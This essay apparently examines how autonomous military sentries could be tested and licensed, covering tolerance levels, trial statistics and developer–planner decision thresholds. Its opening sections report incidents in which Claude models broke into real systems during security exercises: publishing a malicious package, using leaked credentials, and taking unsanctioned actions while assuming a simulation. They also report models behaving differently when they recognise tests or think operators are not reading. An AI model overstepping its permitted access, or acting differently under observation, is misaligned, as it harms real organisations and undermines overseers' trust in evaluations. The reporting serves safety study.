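In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' computers during security exercises. In each exercise, the evaluators asked a model to break into a practice network and find a hidden piece of data. They told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

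In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation.

The evidence suggested that the system was real, and the model was able to recognise this. When Anthropic showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, the copies classed 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion at about 1% of its reasoning steps. For example, when security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

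The researchers also went back to the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, changed the evidence and ran it again. With stronger evidence that the target was real, the model noted that possibility in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned that route only when told outright in a message that the machine was a live host on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of runs, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

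Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that it was attacking a real company but wrongly assumed that the exercise included the company because its name matched the fictional target's. More evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice forbidding access cut the share of reruns in which the model touched the company's systems from about 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. A sentry might therefore shoot a family either because it mistook them for part of an exercise or because it wrongly assumed they were part of its mission. To find out which fault a sentry has, testers would have to vary the evidence that a situation is real separately from the evidence of what the sentry is permitted to do.

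A checkpoint sentry has far fewer options than a hacking agent, since it controls a light, a barrier and a gun and cannot access other people's databases. The models also lacked the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products. But a model can misbehave in this way without a faulty connection. In a separate exercise, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI's *Incident Report* describes the test conditions as deliberately permissive.

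### What this means for simulated war

An army cannot stage thousands of real car bombings, so an artificial sentry would do most of its training in simulation. Anthropic suspects that models trained largely in simulated settings may tend to assume they are in one when they are unsure, though it did not find a single cause for Mythos 5's behaviour. In a small fraction of its training runs, Mythos 5 had excused reckless acts by saying that the website or application was fake, which was true. A sentry that had shot ten thousand simulated drivers without hurting anybody might treat the first real driver as simulated too.

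Simulated tests of such a machine are hard to interpret. When Anthropic recreated the security exercise in a simulation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. In every harmful run, the model had concluded, again correctly, that at least part of the setting was fake. The figures may therefore overstate how often these models would harm real people, but they may also fairly indicate how often the models would cause harm in a real setting they mistook for a simulation.

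The same doubt applies to the first step of staged fielding, in which the sentry only records what it would have done. If the software can detect that its gun is disconnected, its recorded choices may be more or less careful than those it would make with the gun connected.

An AI system may also become less likely to follow an instruction as it takes more turns after receiving it. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when a reminder to leave outside systems alone was the last thing in its context, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. A commander who changes a sentry system's rules in the evening needs to know whether it will still follow them the next morning. A hospital whose rules rarely change would give the system little chance to fail in this way.

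### When a model recognises the test

Models may also behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that misconduct fell to 0% when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, largely because the model had become better at spotting the tests. When researchers weakened the internal signal linked to that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. Practice on staged dilemmas may have contributed by teaching the model what they look like.

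Even experts can find it hard to tell whether a model has good character or is just good at taking tests. Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models could have been trained better, or they could have been aware that they were being evaluated.

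A military exercise contains many clues that it isn't real. The same six soldiers drive all the cars, nobody in the queue is carrying shopping, and the bombs never go off. An artificial sentry that detected these clues might be unusually careful because it was being assessed, or unusually careless because nobody could get hurt. More realistic exercises would reduce both effects but not eliminate them, so testers have to measure how much the sentry's choices depend on such clues.

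### What a hospital record is good for

A hospital trial would still expose gross failures. If the sentry mistakes a folded wheelchair for a weapon, or freezes when two cars arrive together, its developers can find out without anybody being shot. They could also measure reliability by replaying the same arrival 100 times to see how often the decision changes, and by checking whether the sentry performs as well in its tenth hour as in its first.

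A hospital is also a good place to test whether the sentry reports its uncertainty accurately, because the staff soon learn why each driver came. Of the drivers to whom the sentry gives an 80% chance of needing urgent care, about 80% should need it. Those percentages would not hold at the checkpoint, where people speed for other reasons, but a sentry that understates its uncertainty at a hospital will probably also understate it there.

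Testers could also check whether a sentry's answers depend on who it is told will read them. The sentry should not be armed if they find a gap like the one in Mythos 5, which acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary follow-up questions, but in 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators would not read.

Testing the sentry with more hospital arrivals would not show whether it stays restrained when it is allowed to kill, or how it responds to an attacker who has worked out what makes it hold fire. Developers can learn this only by deliberately adding those conditions to the tests.

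### An experiment to measure transfer

Kutasov and colleagues compared models that had the same starting point and different moral training. A similar design could measure transfer from civilian life to war without a live weapon:

1. Developers make 30 copies of one model. Ten get no moral training, ten train on civilian cases and ten on the same amount of military material. Using ten copies of each guards against a lucky training run.
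2. An independent team writes the exam and keeps it from the developers. Some cases call for restraint and others for force.
3. The exam starts at the hospital and moves towards the checkpoint one change at a time. The team first gives the sentry authority to kill, then adds attackers who adapt to it, then degrades its sensors, and finally changes its orders halfway through a shift. A sudden rise in errors shows which change the civilian training failed to prepare it for.
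4. Each copy faces every scenario three times, in a fresh session each time. The testers tell it once that this is an exercise, once that it is real, and once nothing at all. If its choices differ, its score cannot be taken at face value.

Researchers could then calculate how much of the benefit of military training the civilian training had provided:

T = (E₀ − E_c) / (E₀ − E_m)

Here E₀ is the error rate at the simulated checkpoint without moral training, E_c is the rate after civilian training, and E_m is the rate after military training. A value of 1 means civilian training worked as well as military training, and 0 means it had no effect.

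Suppose the copies without moral training fired on 12% of harmless cars, those with civilian training on 9% and those with military training on 6%. T would be 3/6, or 0.5, so civilian training would have achieved half the reduction that military training did. But if the same groups missed 20%, 30% and 10% of the bombers, T for that error would be −10/10, or −1. Civilian training would have made the sentry less likely to fire on anyone, including attackers. Researchers should therefore calculate T separately for each kind of error. They should also publish the raw rates, because T means little when military training hardly helps.

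To find out whether hospital scores predict checkpoint scores, testers would need sentries from several manufacturers, and they should compare only those good enough to pass the hospital stage. Weak models do badly in almost every setting, so including them could produce a strong correlation even if hospital scores didn't predict checkpoint scores among the machines an army might buy.

The exam should also include recordings of real cars approaching gates, where investigators later established who was inside. These would show how the sentry judges actual drivers, but not how drivers would respond to the sentry, because a car in a recording cannot react to the warning light.

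## How much wrongful harm is acceptable, and who may accept it?

Even an exam that measured transfer perfectly would give an army only error rates. Someone would still have to decide whether a sentry that fires on one harmless car in 100, or one in 10,000, is safe enough to install. Engineers and regulators make such decisions about bridges and medicines, and the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue that they should also make them about weapons.

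### A tolerance level for weapons

Simpson and Müller (2016) begin their argument in *Just War and Robots' Killings* with the example of a bridge. Nobody can build a bridge that will never collapse, so engineers build it to withstand stated conditions, such as vehicles of up to five tons and temperatures from −20°C to 50°C, for 100 years. Simpson and Müller call the required degree of reliability the tolerance level. It depends on the bridge's cost and usefulness, how much harm a collapse would do, and who would suffer it.

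The tolerance level also helps settle who is to blame. If the bridge falls because someone drove a seven-ton lorry across it, the driver is at fault. If it falls because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is at fault, and probably the inspector too. But if the river rises to a level expected once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is to blame, because the money needed to make the bridge withstand such a flood could have done more good elsewhere.

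For some products, we can learn very little from a single failure. The malaria drug mefloquine can cause hallucinations. If the tolerance level is one patient in 1,000, a regulator can't tell from one hallucinating patient whether the drug is within that level, and has to look at everyone who took the drug. The same is true of a sentry. Simpson and Müller add that the maker of an acceptable drug may owe a patient compensation without deserving blame. Likewise, if an army's properly licensed sentry shot a driver, the army might owe the driver's family compensation even if nobody had done wrong by installing the sentry.

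They were answering Sparrow's argument about responsibility. On their view, some wrongful deaths could be nobody's fault and the weapon could still be permissible, provided it distributes risk fairly. Arkin would justify a machine by the total number of lives it saves, but a lower total can hide people whose risk has gone up. Simpson and Müller illustrate this with 20 million people who each face a one in 500,000 chance of death, so that about 40 will die. A government could respond in several ways:

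| Policy | Risk afterwards | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as they were before, and those people could reasonably object. Nobody is worse off under G, although half the population gains more than the other half. H would be fairer than G and result in the same number of deaths. Simpson and Müller think no policy like H is possible in war, because a robot removes all the risk to the soldiers it replaces but only some of the risk to civilians. They therefore compare robots to policy G.

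Simpson and Müller set two conditions. The risk to enemy civilians must be lower than an all-human force would impose, and it must be as low as technology allows. The stricter condition determines the tolerance level. A sentry that only matched human guards would fail, though it would meet Riesen's standard. Simpson and Müller also reject the view that an army may increase the risk to enemy civilians to protect its own soldiers.

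### Who gains and who bears the risk?

The guards gain most from a machine sentry, because a bomber can no longer kill them at the barrier. Everyone else on the base and the civilians queuing outside gain if the machine stops more bombs than the guards did, and lose if it stops fewer. Harmless drivers bear the risk of being wrongly shot.

The law protects fighters who are surrendering or badly wounded, so Simpson and Müller's claim that enemy combatants have no complaint about being killed is too broad. Biggar (2023), in *An Ethic of Military Uses of Artificial Intelligence*, adds that an army should kill no more enemy soldiers than military necessity requires, and points out that it would be hard for machines to recognise a genuine surrender. A regulator would need a separate tolerance level for shooting people who are surrendering, since a sentry could be very good at sparing civilians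 and still make that mistake.

An obvious weakness of the comparison with a bridge is that people choose to cross a bridge and benefit from doing so, whereas a family fleeing gunfire has not agreed to be judged by a machine and may get nothing from it. Simpson and Müller illustrate this objection by imagining the world of *The Wind in the Willows* with cars that only Toads own, so that Moles and Badgers can be run over but never get to drive.

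They answer with another example, in which a council builds a dam upstream of villagers who live in a valley that floods. The dam could burst, which is a new danger that nobody asked the villagers to accept, but they have benefited if they are now less likely to drown. Civilians in a war zone already risk being shot by frightened soldiers, so a machine that shoots fewer civilians benefits them in the same way.

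This answer is good but limited, because the council didn't cause the floods, whereas the army that installs the sentry also posted the guards. If the army has no right to be in the town, it can hardly take credit for reducing a danger it created. The dam is a better comparison for an army that has good reason to be there. Simpson and Müller acknowledge that a weapon could meet both their conditions and still be wrong to use, for instance because it made governments too ready to fight.

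An average can also hide a policy like F. Suppose that 900 of the year's 990 harmless vehicles are cars and 90 are old vans that belong to market traders. Human guards fire on 8% of each, about 79 vehicles in all. The sentry fires on 3% of the cars and 20% of the vans, or 45 vehicles. That is over 40% fewer in total, but the sentry is two and a half times as likely as the guards to fire on a trader's van. By Simpson and Müller's own reasoning, the traders have a strong complaint. Testers should therefore report error rates for each recognisable group of people on the road.

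Something like policy H may also be available at a gate, even if not in most battles. In the invented trial described earlier, guards with the new sensors and the governor fired on three harmless cars in 100, while the sentry fired on five. If those guards work by camera from a bunker, they are nearly as safe as they would be at home. Using the sentry instead would then increase the drivers' risk and make the soldiers very little safer. The condition that risk be as low as technology allows should cover arrangements like this one, as well as better versions of the robot.

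None of this amounts to civilian consent. An army could ask the town council, but people living under a foreign garrison may not feel free to refuse. Simpson and Müller accept that civilians will not have consented and conclude that governments must license these weapons only after thorough testing and inspection. They also consider that people might prefer a higher risk of being killed by a human to a lower risk of being killed by a machine. They expect this aversion to fade with familiarity, as it did with supermarket self-checkouts. They may be right about the long run, but a regulator setting a tolerance level now has to decide how much weight to give people's current aversion.

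### A matrix and a community's appetite for risk

Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, propose a way for states to make such decisions together. They adapt a scheme from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science. It divides a risk into four determinants, which would look like this at the checkpoint:

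- **Hazard** is the source of harm. It includes the gun, the sentry's freedom to fire without asking, and any flaw in how it recognises people.
- **Exposure** covers whatever is within reach, such as drivers, the queue, nearby soldiers and the power line behind the gate.
- **Vulnerability** is whatever makes them easier to harm. A deaf driver may not hear a warning, and a poor family may be unable to move to a safer district.
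- **Response** covers whatever reduces the harm, such as a remote off switch, a limit on the sentry's hours, or outside audits.

Each determinant consists of specific factors, called drivers, which can interact. Dusk and dust together may blind a camera that could cope with either alone. One driver can also trigger another. If the warning light fails, harmless cars don't slow down, and the sentry treats their speed as a sign of hostility. An engineer who assessed the light and the software separately might rate both risks as small and miss how one failure leads to the other.

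Blanchard and colleagues also count risks from outside the weapon, such as political pressure to skip tests, and risks that regulation itself creates. Excessive regulation could prevent the use of a machine that would have protected civilians.

Officials would then place each risk in a matrix. The article's example has five levels of severity, from minimal to major, and five equal bands of likelihood. Each combination is rated negligible, low, high or extreme. The bands are far too wide for weapons. A major harm with any probability up to 20% is rated low, and a serious one negligible. A sentry that killed one harmless driver in 20 would therefore get the same low rating as one that killed one in a million. Blanchard and colleagues offer the matrix only as a starting point and discuss replacing its bands with continuous scales, which would be a large improvement.

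Their treatment of weak evidence is more useful. They would adjust each probability according to how much the assessors know, so that a low estimate based on poor data could count the same as a higher one based on good data. If a developer had tested the sentry only in simulation, the sentry's risk rating would go up, which would give the developer a reason to gather real evidence.

The matrix gives the size of a risk, but not whether it is worth taking. For that, Blanchard and colleagues turn to what they call risk appetite, the amount of risk a community will take in pursuit of its aims. They want military bodies, civilians, humanitarian organisations and others to work this out by deliberation. To make the trade-offs explicit, they borrow a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy, which can be written as:

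W = (I × a) / (C × b)

Here I is how badly the weapon interferes with a principle such as distinction, C is how important the competing interest is in this case, and a and b are the general weights of the two. A high W favours protecting the principle, so the community should tolerate little risk. If a and b are equal, a resident of the street who rates the interference at 4 and the defence of the base at 2 gets a W of 2, which favours the drivers. A commander who rates the interference the same but the defence of the base at 16 gets 0.25 and reaches the opposite conclusion. They can use the formula to find exactly where they disagree, but not to decide who is right. Blanchard and colleagues don't supply numbers of their own because states have not agreed on any.

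They also acknowledge that it is hard to say who belongs to the community. They have the international community in mind, since these weapons cross borders. But delegates in Geneva would not face the risk at this gate. If governments accepted a risk that the people on the road would refuse, many would gain from a danger that only a few faced, which is what made policy F objectionable. Residents should at least see the proposed error rate and have their response recorded before anyone approves it.

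Biggar doubts that any fixed number could make the risk to civilians proportionate. How much risk an army may impose on civilians depends on how important its objective is, whether it has safer ways to achieve it, and what political consequences civilian deaths would have. A graver threat justifies a greater risk. Biggar thinks this could sometimes justify even fully autonomous weapons, but only if those in charge have honestly considered the worst case and decided that they could bear it. If they could not, they should risk defeat instead.

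This argument is convincing for bystanders near a real bomber, because proportionality compares harm to them with the military advantage of stopping the attack. It is less convincing for a family that the sentry mistakes for bombers, since shooting them brings no military advantage. Commanders under threat are also the most likely to exaggerate it. A regulator could set a limit on the rate of mistaken identity that no commander may exceed, and commanders could demand a lower rate when the danger is slight.

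### Which official may sign?

The American armed forces already have a rule about who may accept a risk. Their safety standard for military equipment, MIL-STD-882E (currently in force as the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety*, 2023), requires programmes to eliminate hazards where they can and minimise the rest. A named official must then accept any remaining risk before anyone is exposed to it, and greater risks require more senior officials. For a hazard that could kill someone, the rule works roughly as follows. The probabilities are examples from the previous edition, for one item of equipment over its life.

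| Probability of a death | Risk level | Who may accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 | High | The armed service's acquisition executive, its most senior buyer |
| Between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 1,000 | Serious | The executive officer in charge of a group of programmes |
| Below 1 in 1 million | Medium | The manager of the programme |

The risk's rank depends heavily on what officials count. Suppose the sentry wrongly fires on one harmless car in 10,000. The risk per car ranks as serious. But about 9,900 harmless cars will approach one gate at speed in ten years, and the chance that the sentry shoots at least one of them is about 63%. The risk over the sentry's life therefore ranks as high, and the decision goes to the acquisition executive. A programme office could get approval more easily by quoting the rate per car, so officials should state how many cars, gates and years any tolerance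 level covers.

This system has an advantage over a forum, because an investigator can find out afterwards who accepted the risk and what they knew. But it sets no upper limit on risk, and only requires that someone more senior accept a greater one. Every official in the table also works for the organisation that benefits from the weapon. The latest revision of the standard was part of a Pentagon plan to reduce civilian harm, but the Pentagon still approves its own weapons, whereas a drug company can't license its own drugs, however senior the executive who signs. Simpson and Müller's proposal needs a regulator outside the programme to set the limit. Military officials of the appropriate rank could then decide whether to accept risks below it.

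### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a regulator sets the ceiling at one wrongful shooting per 1,000 harmless cars, and the sentry faces 500 harmless cars in trials and spares all of them. This is weak evidence that the sentry meets the ceiling, because one that wrongly fires on one car in 500, twice the permitted rate, would still have about a 37% chance of sparing all 500.

To find out how many trials are enough, let p be the true failure rate and n the number of trials. If the trials are independent, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence looks for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

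(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n clean trials, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For the sentry's 500 cars, that is 3/500, or one in 167. A single failure raises the number of trials needed by more than half. The table assumes 990 harmless cars a year at one gate:

| To show a rate below | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure | Time at one gate |
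|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 4 to 6 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | 3 to 5 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 | 30 to 48 years |

The rate of missed bombers is even harder to measure, because only ten bombers arrive each year. The sentry would have to stop 29 in a row, which would take nearly three years, to show that it misses fewer than one in ten. Showing that it misses fewer than one in 100 would require stopping 299 in a row, which would take 30 years. Testers would need to stage attacks to get enough cases.

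The cars in the trials must also resemble those the sentry will meet in use. The sentry must not change during the trials, so strictly speaking, the count must restart if it is retrained. A sentry that is good enough to pass may also fail by chance, which matters to its developer.

Comparing the sentry with human guards can take far fewer trials than proving that it very rarely fires on harmless cars. If guards are known to fire on 8% of harmless cars and the sentry's true rate is 5%, about 340 cars would give testers an 80% chance of showing that the sentry is better, with 95% confidence. If the sentry's true rate is 7.2%, only a tenth lower than the guards', they would need about 7,000. Simpson and Müller's requirement that a robot be safer than soldiers is therefore fairly easy to test when soldiers make many mistakes and the robot makes far fewer, but much harder to test as the soldiers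 improve.

### RAND's calculation for self-driving cars

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock made the same kind of calculation for cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were at least that safe, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take 12.5 years.

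That assumes perfect driving. If the cars sometimes killed people, but 20% less often than human drivers, the same fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of showing the difference. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone before selling them. They recommended simulations and other methods, limited pilot schemes, and regulations designed to change as evidence came in.

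More than 20 years before the RAND report, aerospace papers by Butler and Finelli and by Littlewood and Strigini had argued that no feasible amount of testing could establish the extreme reliability that people expect of flight software. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, complains that the report mentions neither paper. In the same exchange, Phil Koopman, another safety engineer, calls the report dated and says that researchers have since explored many further limits to such calculations. RAND's mileage figure is the minimum under favourable assumptions, so reaching it would not by itself prove that a car was acceptably safe.

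Waymo's driverless taxis have now covered 271.3 million miles, almost exactly the distance in RAND's simplest case. At the human fatality rate RAND used, one would expect about three deaths over that distance, which is too few for a useful comparison of deaths alone. But crashes that seriously injure or kill someone are much more common. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.21 such crashes per million miles, so about 14 million miles without one would be enough to show a lower rate. Waymo's cars have had a few, but their record is so much longer than that, and their rate so far below the benchmark, that the advantage is clear.

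Validators can show that a machine is better than people much sooner if it is far better than if it is only slightly better. Near misses could serve as evidence about the sentry, as serious-injury crashes do for Waymo, if they have the same causes as wrongful shootings. But Waymo collected most of its evidence by carrying passengers on public roads, after it had decided that the cars were safe enough. An army that did the same would collect most of its evidence by exposing people on the road to an armed sentry.

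RAND has also argued against waiting, in *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*. In one scenario, Americans can buy self-driving cars from 2020 that are only 10% safer than the average human driver. The cars are about 90% safer by 2035, and by 2070 they have saved an estimated 1.1 million lives. Most of that benefit depends on the cars improving after release. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, it would take about 51 billion miles to show that cars caused 10% fewer deaths, so a government that wanted to release them once they were 10% safer couldn't know from test-driving that they had reached that level.

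The argument is weaker for the sentry. Better cars benefit people who use the same roads as the early ones, while a driver shot in the sentry's first year gains nothing if it has improved by the tenth. The sentry could also get worse over time as the enemy adapts to it. Delay still leads to more deaths if the guards are killing more people than the sentry would, but an army can reduce those deaths in the meantime by giving the guards better equipment.

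### When every copy makes the same mistake

All these calculations treat trials as independent, but copies of one model don't fail independently. Suppose an army installs the same sentry at 200 gates, and 198,000 harmless cars a year approach those gates too fast. If the sentries wrongly shoot at one in every 1,000 of these cars, they will shoot at about 198 a year. If the errors are unrelated, each gate will have about one a year, and investigators can learn from the early ones.

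But suppose all 198 have the same cause. On the first freezing night of winter, an aid agency hands out foil blankets, and the sentry mistakes crumpled foil on a back seat for the casing of a bomb. It fires on 198 families before morning. The average for the year is still one in 1,000, so both cases would meet the regulator's ceiling. But in the second case, nobody has time to notice and correct the fault, and 3,000 clean trials in the summer would not have revealed it.

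Correlation also reduces what a tester can learn from a large number of trials. A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how much:

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here m is the number of trials held under the same conditions, and r is how strongly their results are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Suppose testers run 3,000 trials without a failure over 30 nights, 100 a night, and r is 0.1. Those trials are equivalent to about 275 independent ones. By the rule of three, the testers have shown a failure rate below about one in 90, rather than the one in 1,000 they could claim if all 3,000 trials were independent. If r were 1, the 3,000 trials would be equivalent to only 30 independent ones. An army with 200 gates could record 3,000 cars in less than a week, but all in the same season and with the same version of the software.

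Human guards' failures are also correlated, since guards at every gate may be quicker to shoot after a bombing. But guards differ in eyesight, temperament and experience, so a foil blanket is unlikely to fool all of them. Machines have the advantage that engineers who find a fault can correct it in every copy, although an enemy who finds it first can exploit it at every gate.

A malfunction can also set off a chain of unintended attacks, as Blanchard and colleagues note. If the sentries share alerts, a mistaken shot at one gate could raise the next sentry's estimate of the risk of attack, so that it fires more readily. Testers would miss this if they examined only one sentry at a time.

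A regulator should therefore limit both the average rate of wrongful harm and the harm that a single fault could do before someone stops it. The army could install new software at a few gates first, or use two independently developed models so that a fault in one affected only half the gates, although it would have to test both. It could also have every sentry lose permission to fire after a suspected wrongful shooting at any gate, until a person had found the cause. An enemy who learned of this rule could stage a wrongful shooting at one gate to disarm the rest, so guards would need to be ready to take over at all 200 gates.

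## How developers and planners with different risk tolerances agree or disagree on stages

An army that wants sentries at 200 gates may disagree with the manufacturer about when the sentries are ready. The military planner worries mostly about bombs getting through, while the developer worries about its product killing a family. They could study the same test results and reach different decisions in good faith. They can use basic decision theory to work out how much they disagree and what would lead them to agree.

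### A threshold for each side

They first have to agree on what a bad sentry is. Say that a good one wrongly fires on one harmless car in 1,000 and a bad one on five. Let q be the probability that this sentry is bad, L the loss from fielding a bad sentry, and D the loss from withholding a good one, which would have made fewer mistakes than the guards. If the two correct decisions cost nothing, the expected loss is qL from fielding the sentry and (1 − q)D from withholding it. A party should therefore field it when

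qL < (1 − q)D, or q < D/(D + L)

Only the ratio of L to D matters, so D can be 1 for both parties. Suppose the planner thinks fielding a bad sentry is four times as harmful as withholding a good one. Then L is 4, and the planner's threshold is 1/5, or 0.20. If the developer sets L at 49, perhaps because every copy it sells would have the same fault, its threshold is 1/50, or 0.02.

At the start, both think the sentry is as likely to be bad as good, so q is 0.5. They agree on a trial that good sentries pass 90% of the time and bad ones 30%. (A trial with 500 harmless cars that allows one wrongful shot would give nearly these figures.) Because a good sentry is three times as likely to pass, each pass divides the odds that the sentry is bad by three. After n passes in a row, q is 1/(1 + 3ⁿ).

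| Passes in a row | q | Planner (threshold 0.20) | Developer (threshold 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | Withhold | Withhold |
| 1 | 0.25 | Withhold | Withhold |
| 2 | 0.10 | Field | Withhold |
| 3 | 0.036 | Field | Withhold |
| 4 | 0.012 | Field | Field |

The developer thinks a bad sentry is about 12 times as harmful as the planner does, but wants only two more trials. Those trials would involve another 1,000 cars, roughly a year's harmless traffic at one gate. When trials are informative and independent, fairly little extra testing can settle disagreements caused by even large differences in values.

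A failure changes the odds that a sentry is bad more than a pass does. Bad sentries fail 70% of the time and good ones 10%, so one failure makes those odds seven times higher. After one failure, the planner would want four passes instead of two, and the developer six instead of four.

### Starting with a smaller job

The developer and planner could also agree to restrict the sentry's use. After two passes, they might let it fire only during a curfew, with residents warned and the road closed. If these limits cut the developer's L to 5, the developer's threshold rises to 1/6, or about 0.17. Since q is 0.10, both now accept limited use, and they can postpone wider use until the sentry has passed two more trials. They need to agree on what the trials show and what each stage permits, but they can still disagree about how bad a wrongful shooting is.

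But a sentry that works only during curfews also does less good. If D falls to 0.5, the developer's threshold drops to 0.5/5.5, or about 0.09, and the developer will refuse. When q is 0.10, limited use is acceptable only to someone whose L is less than nine times their D. So a narrow envelope helps only if it removes much more of the harm than of the benefit.

The limited use may also produce little evidence, because few harmless cars drive up to a gate during a curfew. The sentry could take years to encounter the 500 it needs for a third trial. The planner and developer would probably have to stage that trial elsewhere, and before the limited use begins they should decide who will pay for it.

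### What breaks the agreement

The calculation assumes that each trial adds new evidence. Suppose 5% of bad sentries have a fault that appears only in frost, and every trial takes place in summer. Those sentries pass as often as good ones do, so q cannot fall below about 0.05. The planner would still be satisfied after two passes, but the developer would need a winter trial, however many summer trials the sentries had passed.

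Developers and planners may also start from different beliefs. A developer who has seen the model fail in the laboratory might begin with a q of 0.9, while a planner impressed by a demonstration might begin with 0.1. The planner would field the sentry without any trials, and the developer would want six passes. After six passes, the developer's estimate is 0.012 and the planner's is close to zero. Trials can therefore end this disagreement if both sides interpret them the same way, but not if the developer also thinks the trials are too easy.

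Some people will not put a finite figure on L. The threshold approaches zero as L grows, and no trial can make q exactly zero, so no trial can satisfy them. Someone who believes that a machine must never decide to kill has no threshold, because they object to good sentries as well as bad ones. Planners can be equally absolute, for instance if they refuse on principle to let a supplier limit how they use what they buy.

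The last problem is distrust, since a developer who accepts limited use may still suspect that a commander under attack will switch the sentry to full use. If h is the probability of that switch, the developer's expected L is 5(1 − h) + 49h, or 5 + 44h. With D still at 1 and q at 0.10, this has to stay below 9, so h must be less than about 0.09. A developer who sees one chance in ten that the army will break the limits should therefore refuse, even if they agree with the planner about everything else. A mechanical lock on the gun outside curfew hours, with a log that outsiders can read, would do more to reduce this distrust than another promise from the army, which would have little effect.

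### Producer's risk and consumer's risk

Armies and their suppliers have long dealt with a version of this problem in acceptance tests, which determine whether the buyer has to take delivery. In statistics, the producer's risk is the chance that a good product fails the test, and the consumer's risk is the chance that a bad one passes. The two sides agree in the contract on what counts as good and bad, how much testing to do and how many failures to allow. American military handbooks on reliability testing contain standard plans in which each side accepts a risk of, for example, 10% or 20%.

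For the sentry, the error rates of one and five in 1,000 give these risks:

| Test | Producer's risk (a good sentry fails) | Consumer's risk (a bad sentry passes) |
|---|---|---|
| One trial of 500 cars, one wrongful shot allowed | 9% | 29% |
| Two such trials, both passed | 17% | 8% |
| Four such trials, all passed | 31% | 0.7% |
| One trial of 2,000 cars, three wrongful shots allowed | 14% | 1% |

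Requiring a sentry to pass four tests in a row protects the people on the road well but rejects almost a third of good sentries. Pooling the same 2,000 cars into one test protects people nearly as well and rejects fewer than half as many good sentries. A cautious developer and an impatient planner should both prefer the pooled test.

Even when the consumer's risk is low, many of the sentries that pass can be bad. Suppose a good design has a rounded 90% chance of passing each trial, a bad one has a 30% chance, and 900 of every 1,000 designs submitted to the army are bad. After two trials, 81 of the 900 bad designs pass, and so do 81 of the 100 good ones. Half the approved designs are bad, although the consumer's risk is only 9%. The army therefore needs to know how often its suppliers submit good designs, as well as how demanding its tests are.

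The names "producer" and "consumer" can also mislead. When faulty ordinary equipment such as a radio passes its test, the consumer suffers because soldiers have to rely on it. If a faulty sentry passed, many of the victims would be drivers, who are neither producer nor consumer and have no part in negotiating the contract. The producer may also want a stricter test than the consumer does, as when a company wants to hold back a product that its customer is keen to use.

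### What developers, officers and the public accept

In 2019, Baobao Zhang, Markus Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers. 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, while only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. This suggests that many developers object to particular uses rather than to armies in general. But the respondents had published at leading conferences, so they may not represent the engineers who choose to work for defence companies.

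Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and researcher, surveyed officers at American war colleges. They were more inclined to trust military AI when people supervised it closely and when it reduced civilian casualties while protecting their own troops. These officers resemble the planner in the example, who cares about both kinds of loss but gives more weight than the developer does to the harm of going without the machine.

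The public appears to include both people who would accept autonomous weapons past some threshold and people who would prohibit them outright. In a 28-country Ipsos poll published in 2021 and commissioned by opponents of autonomous weapons, 61% of respondents opposed their use. About two-thirds of that 61% said the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. But in an experiment by Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka, Americans' attitudes depended significantly on whether they believed the weapons made more errors than human-operated ones. Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, found in 2016 that Americans were also more supportive when the weapons protected American troops. People may reject the weapons in general and still accept one they believe would save lives.

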